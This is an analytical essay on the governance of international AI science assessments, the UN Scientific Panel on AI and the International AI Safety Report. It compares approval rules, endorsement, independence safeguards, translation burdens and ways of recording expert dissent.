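UNSCEAR avoids this delay because governments review its drafts but do not approve them. The General Assembly later passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some political weight. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR does not cover safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology. AI changes quickly, and governments care a great deal about the money involved.

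The UN Panel has even less government involvement than UNSCEAR. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings need no UN approval, and the resolution that created the Panel does not call for governments to review drafts. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

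The Panel can publish an unwelcome brief without governments' permission, but its members know that governments still influence its future. Governments appoint the members, and many governments could help to fund the Panel. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, they may also decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

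### The United States and the 2026 AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report's rule was tested in early 2026, when the United States declined to back the new edition after backing the 2025 one. According to Bengio, US officials gave feedback on earlier drafts and then decided not to sign the final version.

It is unclear whether they objected to the content. The US government had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, so the decision may have had more to do with a general retreat from international agreements. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not explain the decision when a journalist asked.

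The report came out anyway. Because the chair had the final say, the refusal deprived the report of an endorsement but did not delay it or give US officials a veto over the text. If the report had needed unanimous government approval, the same refusal could have held up the whole report.

The lost US endorsement still matters, because many of the leading AI companies are American and the US government has more power over them than any other government does. Bengio said that the more consensus there was around the world, the better. But American companies had reviewed the draft, and the missing signature didn't change the evidence in it. Since the report has to appear every year, publishing without one signature seems a smaller problem than delaying the report to get it.

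Frequent updates would make endorsement harder to interpret. A government that endorsed the synthesis edition in February might not support a chapter that the authors rewrote in May. The simplest solution is to collect endorsements only for the synthesis edition and state on each update that no government has endorsed it.

### A two-thirds vote

Morse and colleagues looked for an approval rule between the IPCC's and the AI Safety Report's. In their proposal, working groups could publish preliminary drafts without asking governments, so only the annual report would need a two-thirds vote of the 40-state council.

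The experts' text would be the default. Any state could add a footnote dissenting from a passage, but changing the wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to reservations, which let a state join a treaty while objecting to some of its paragraphs. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

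A report is much more likely to pass under a two-thirds rule than under unanimity. If each of the 40 states independently had an 80% chance of approving a report, it would get the 27 votes needed for two-thirds about 98% of the time. It would get all 40 votes about once in 7,500 attempts (0.8^40). Governments often vote in blocs, so the 98% figure is too optimistic, but under a two-thirds rule a single government could no longer stop publication.

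Fourteen governments could block an amendment, which protects the experts' text, but they could also deny the report the 27 votes it needs. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. One option would be a deadline, after which the expert committee could publish its own version with the vote printed at the front.

Their paper also gives two different rules for approving the working groups' reports: a two-thirds majority in the section on the expert committee, and consensus in the section on the working groups. Perhaps they meant that a group would first agree by consensus and the committee would then vote. But according to the executive summary, the groups need only consult the committee before finalising a report, which would not require a vote.

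Under consensus, one member of a 15-person working group could hold up a report due every six months, while a two-thirds rule would need only ten votes. A two-thirds rule with named dissents therefore seems better for updates. The groups could save consensus for the annual report, when they have more time to reach it.

### A fast report beside a slow one

Pouget and colleagues argued that changing the voting rule would not be enough. Their paper came out in August 2024, a month after an expert workshop on what should follow the first AI Safety Report. It mainly argues that no single process can be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous and also win governments' support.

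Updating a report frequently can conflict with getting broad agreement on it. A report only on the risks of advanced AI can be written quickly, but it may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI's benefits. A broader report appeals to more countries but gives them more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is easier to defend than unpublished company data, but it is also older. Scientists work faster without government involvement, but officials are more likely to accept a text they helped write.

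They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. An independent group of scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing its scope. Because the scientists would not need governments' approval, they could also discuss forecasts and scenarios, which governments might otherwise politicise.

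The independent report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies. None was ideal. The institutes were new and came from a small group of friendly countries, the OECD had a reputation as a club of rich nations, and the Science Council often depended on funding for single projects.

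They wanted the two reports to share advisers and joint events but keep separate timetables, so that a dispute at the UN could not delay the scientists. They also warned the UN against relying too heavily on the independent report, because countries that had little part in it might then reject the UN's report too.

Governments created something different. The table compares the plan with the two assessments that now exist.

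| | Planned UN report | Planned independent report | UN Panel | AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Several years | A year or less | A year, plus thematic briefs | About a year |
| Scope | Broad | Risks of advanced AI | Broad | Emerging risks |
| Governments' role | Help write and approve it | Endorse its scope at most | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers |

There are now two fast, expert-led assessments, but no slow one negotiated by governments. Bengio's position in both connects them more closely than Pouget and colleagues may have had in mind. At the June briefing, Ressa called the AI Safety Report an important source for the Panel. Having the same chair helps prevent duplication, but it also gives one person's judgement unusual influence over both accounts of the evidence.

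Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The warning about dilution looks mistaken so far. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, and some critics thought its July report focused too much on catastrophic risks.

It is harder to tell whether the Panel has gained legitimacy. Governments praised it warmly in June, but they had not yet seen its report and disagreed about what the report should contain. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, asked whether it would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones, while India wanted the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the Panel would make no recommendations, so some of the governments that welcomed it were expecting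 advice it cannot give.

Probably no single process can do everything, but one institution can run more than one process. Robert Trager, who contributed to both papers, later proposed with Morse and Lall that one UN body should publish quick drafts and put only the annual report to a vote. Pouget and colleagues feared that a political process would compromise a scientific one in the same institution. That risk would remain under the later plan, because the council that voted on the annual report would also approve the members of the expert committee. Still, one body with two approval rules would cost less than two bodies, and readers would have only one set of findings to follow.

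### The UN Panel's independence

If governments do not approve a report, readers have to trust the people who wrote it. A week after the Panel's first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not yet given readers enough reason to trust it.

Tucker and colleagues were concerned about both companies and states. The Panel had warned that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues also thought it was unclear whether states could filter the Panel's findings. The Panel's rules include no approval step, which partly addresses this concern, but states could still apply pressure through money, appointments or the coming review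 of the Panel's mandate.

At the June briefing, Ressa listed the Panel's safeguards. Members disclose their interests, as the resolution requires, and the Panel limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. She said members raise any concern about undue influence openly within the Panel. But outsiders cannot check this because the disclosures and discussions are confidential.

Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish its method (including what counts as consensus), its members' interests and records of its discussions. They also wanted a standing committee with rules for when members must step aside, pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular report, and a clear separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC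 keeps them confidential but has a committee to review them.

Some of these requests would slow updates more than others. The Panel could publish its method and its members' interests once and then keep them up to date, which would hardly slow a brief. Publishing a record of every discussion would take work each time, and members might speak less freely if they knew their employers or governments would read it. A short note with each update could instead list the authors, anyone who stepped aside and the result of the vote.

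### Too many texts for small delegations

Suppose a government official spends three working days reviewing each of the eight updates in the sample timetable and ten days on the synthesis edition. That makes 34 days a year, or about 15% of a full-time job. A large foreign ministry could manage this easily, but in a small one the same person may also cover trade, telecommunications and cybercrime. The work would also be uneven, because four of the updates would come out together in August.

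The June briefing showed how unevenly governments can take part. Thirty of the 193 member states spoke in their own names. Saint Kitts and Nevis spoke for the 14 members of the Caribbean Community, none of which made a separate statement. The EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs and promised more questions in writing. Algeria's representative ran out of time while asking where developing countries should focus their limited resources.

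A yearly report does not necessarily give small delegations enough time to read it. The Panel published its almost 60-page July report five days before the Global Dialogue began, and two of those days were a weekend. South Korea had asked to see the report early so that delegations could arrive prepared. Short chapters published over the year would have given small delegations more time to read the same material.

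The burden therefore comes mostly from being asked to respond. Making comments optional would not help much, because governments with more staff would comment on everything and gain more influence over the text. A fairer rule would bar all governments from commenting on individual updates and give each of them six weeks to comment on the synthesis edition.

Small countries could also share the reading. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes, has 108 members, according to Digital Watch. If ten of them each followed one subject and sent the others a two-page summary, no single official would have to read everything. A reviewer from one country might overlook what matters to another, so each government would still need to read the chapters most important to it.

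### Waiting for translations

Frequent publication could give English speakers a permanent head start. Speakers of four of the six UN languages already had to rely on a summary of the UN Panel's July report. The AI Safety Report's team also used translated summaries for its 2024 interim edition, and the UK's science department (DSIT) offers them in languages including French and Russian on its page for the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*.

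Translating eight 20-page updates a year into the other five UN languages would produce 800 pages. Translating only a two-page summary of each would reduce this to 80 pages, few enough to finish before publication. The body could then release each update in English on the same day as its translated summaries, and translate the synthesis edition in full.

AI can speed up translation, but people still need to check it. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a medical translation that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the Panel's brief on the subject also found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. The six UN languages have far more training data than most, so errors in them are probably rarer. Governments working in other languages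 would need local experts to check their translations.

A summary cannot fully replace the complete text, since it may omit the uncertainty or test settings that a specialist needs. For an urgent briefing, though, it seems better to publish the English version at once, with the date each translation is due, than to make all readers wait until every page is translated.

### Experts who can spare the time

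Fast schedules favour experts whose employers let them attend several meetings a week. Ressa said every member of the UN Panel had spent far more time on it than expected. A professor with a light teaching load or a researcher at a large company can probably find the extra time more easily than someone who runs a small department in a poorer country. Without support, frequent updates could leave a panel's active members less diverse than its full membership.

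The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. After a productive retreat in Madrid, Bengio asked governments to fund more in-person meetings. But travel funding does not make up for lost working time. Paying 40 members for one day a week each would cost as much as eight full-time posts, which is a lot for a panel that depends on voluntary contributions. It would, however, pay for the time of the people who are otherwise most likely to drop out.

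Permanent staff could reduce members' workload by writing first drafts, leaving members to judge the evidence. But the staff would also gain influence over what members saw, and the UN Panel's staff come from UN organisations with their own interests in AI policy. Members would need to choose the questions and have direct access to the underlying studies.

A team of five writing an update could represent only a few of the more than 30 countries that the UN Panel's 40 members come from. The Panel's working groups already let all members read their drafts and attend their meetings. For updates, the Panel could add a ten-day period for written comments, which would suit people in distant time zones better than another video call. It should not treat silence as agreement, because the members with the least time would be the most likely to miss the deadline.

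### Recording dissent

Authors who have to finish a text quickly may leave out a disagreement instead of explaining it. Tucker and colleagues complained that the July report smoothed over disagreements to present a consensus, even though the Panel's mandate includes documenting them. They pointed out that disagreement is normal among 40 experts from different fields and regions.

The Panel had a procedure for dissent. Bengio explained that each member could read the finished report and decide whether to sign off on it. If a member refused, the report would still be published, with the disagreement stated at the end. Nobody refused, so the published version contains no dissenting statement.

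That result is hard to interpret because the members were approving the whole text. If a report contained 200 findings and each of the 40 members disagreed with ten of them, every member might still sign, since each would accept 95% of the report. Yet each finding would have two opponents on average, and a few could have ten or more if the disagreements clustered. Readers would see the same unanimous sign-off either way.

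The 2024 interim edition of the AI Safety Report recorded dissent more openly. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a short statement objecting that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues mention the statement as a sign of the report's limits, but it also shows that a chair with full editorial control can print an objection without giving in to it.

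Updates could go further by recording dissent on each main finding. If 40 members voted on ten findings in an online form, at half a minute per vote, their combined voting time would be a little over three hours. The update could then report, for example, that 34 members agreed with a finding, four disagreed and two did not vote, and include up to 100 words from the dissenters. Members who feared trouble with an employer or government could have their votes counted without their names.

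A politician could misuse a vote count by quoting the four opponents as proof that the science is unsettled. Requiring dissenters to cite evidence would help readers judge whether an objection was serious. It would also give whoever writes the next update a specific claim to check, and if new evidence proved the dissenters right, readers could see who noticed the problem first.
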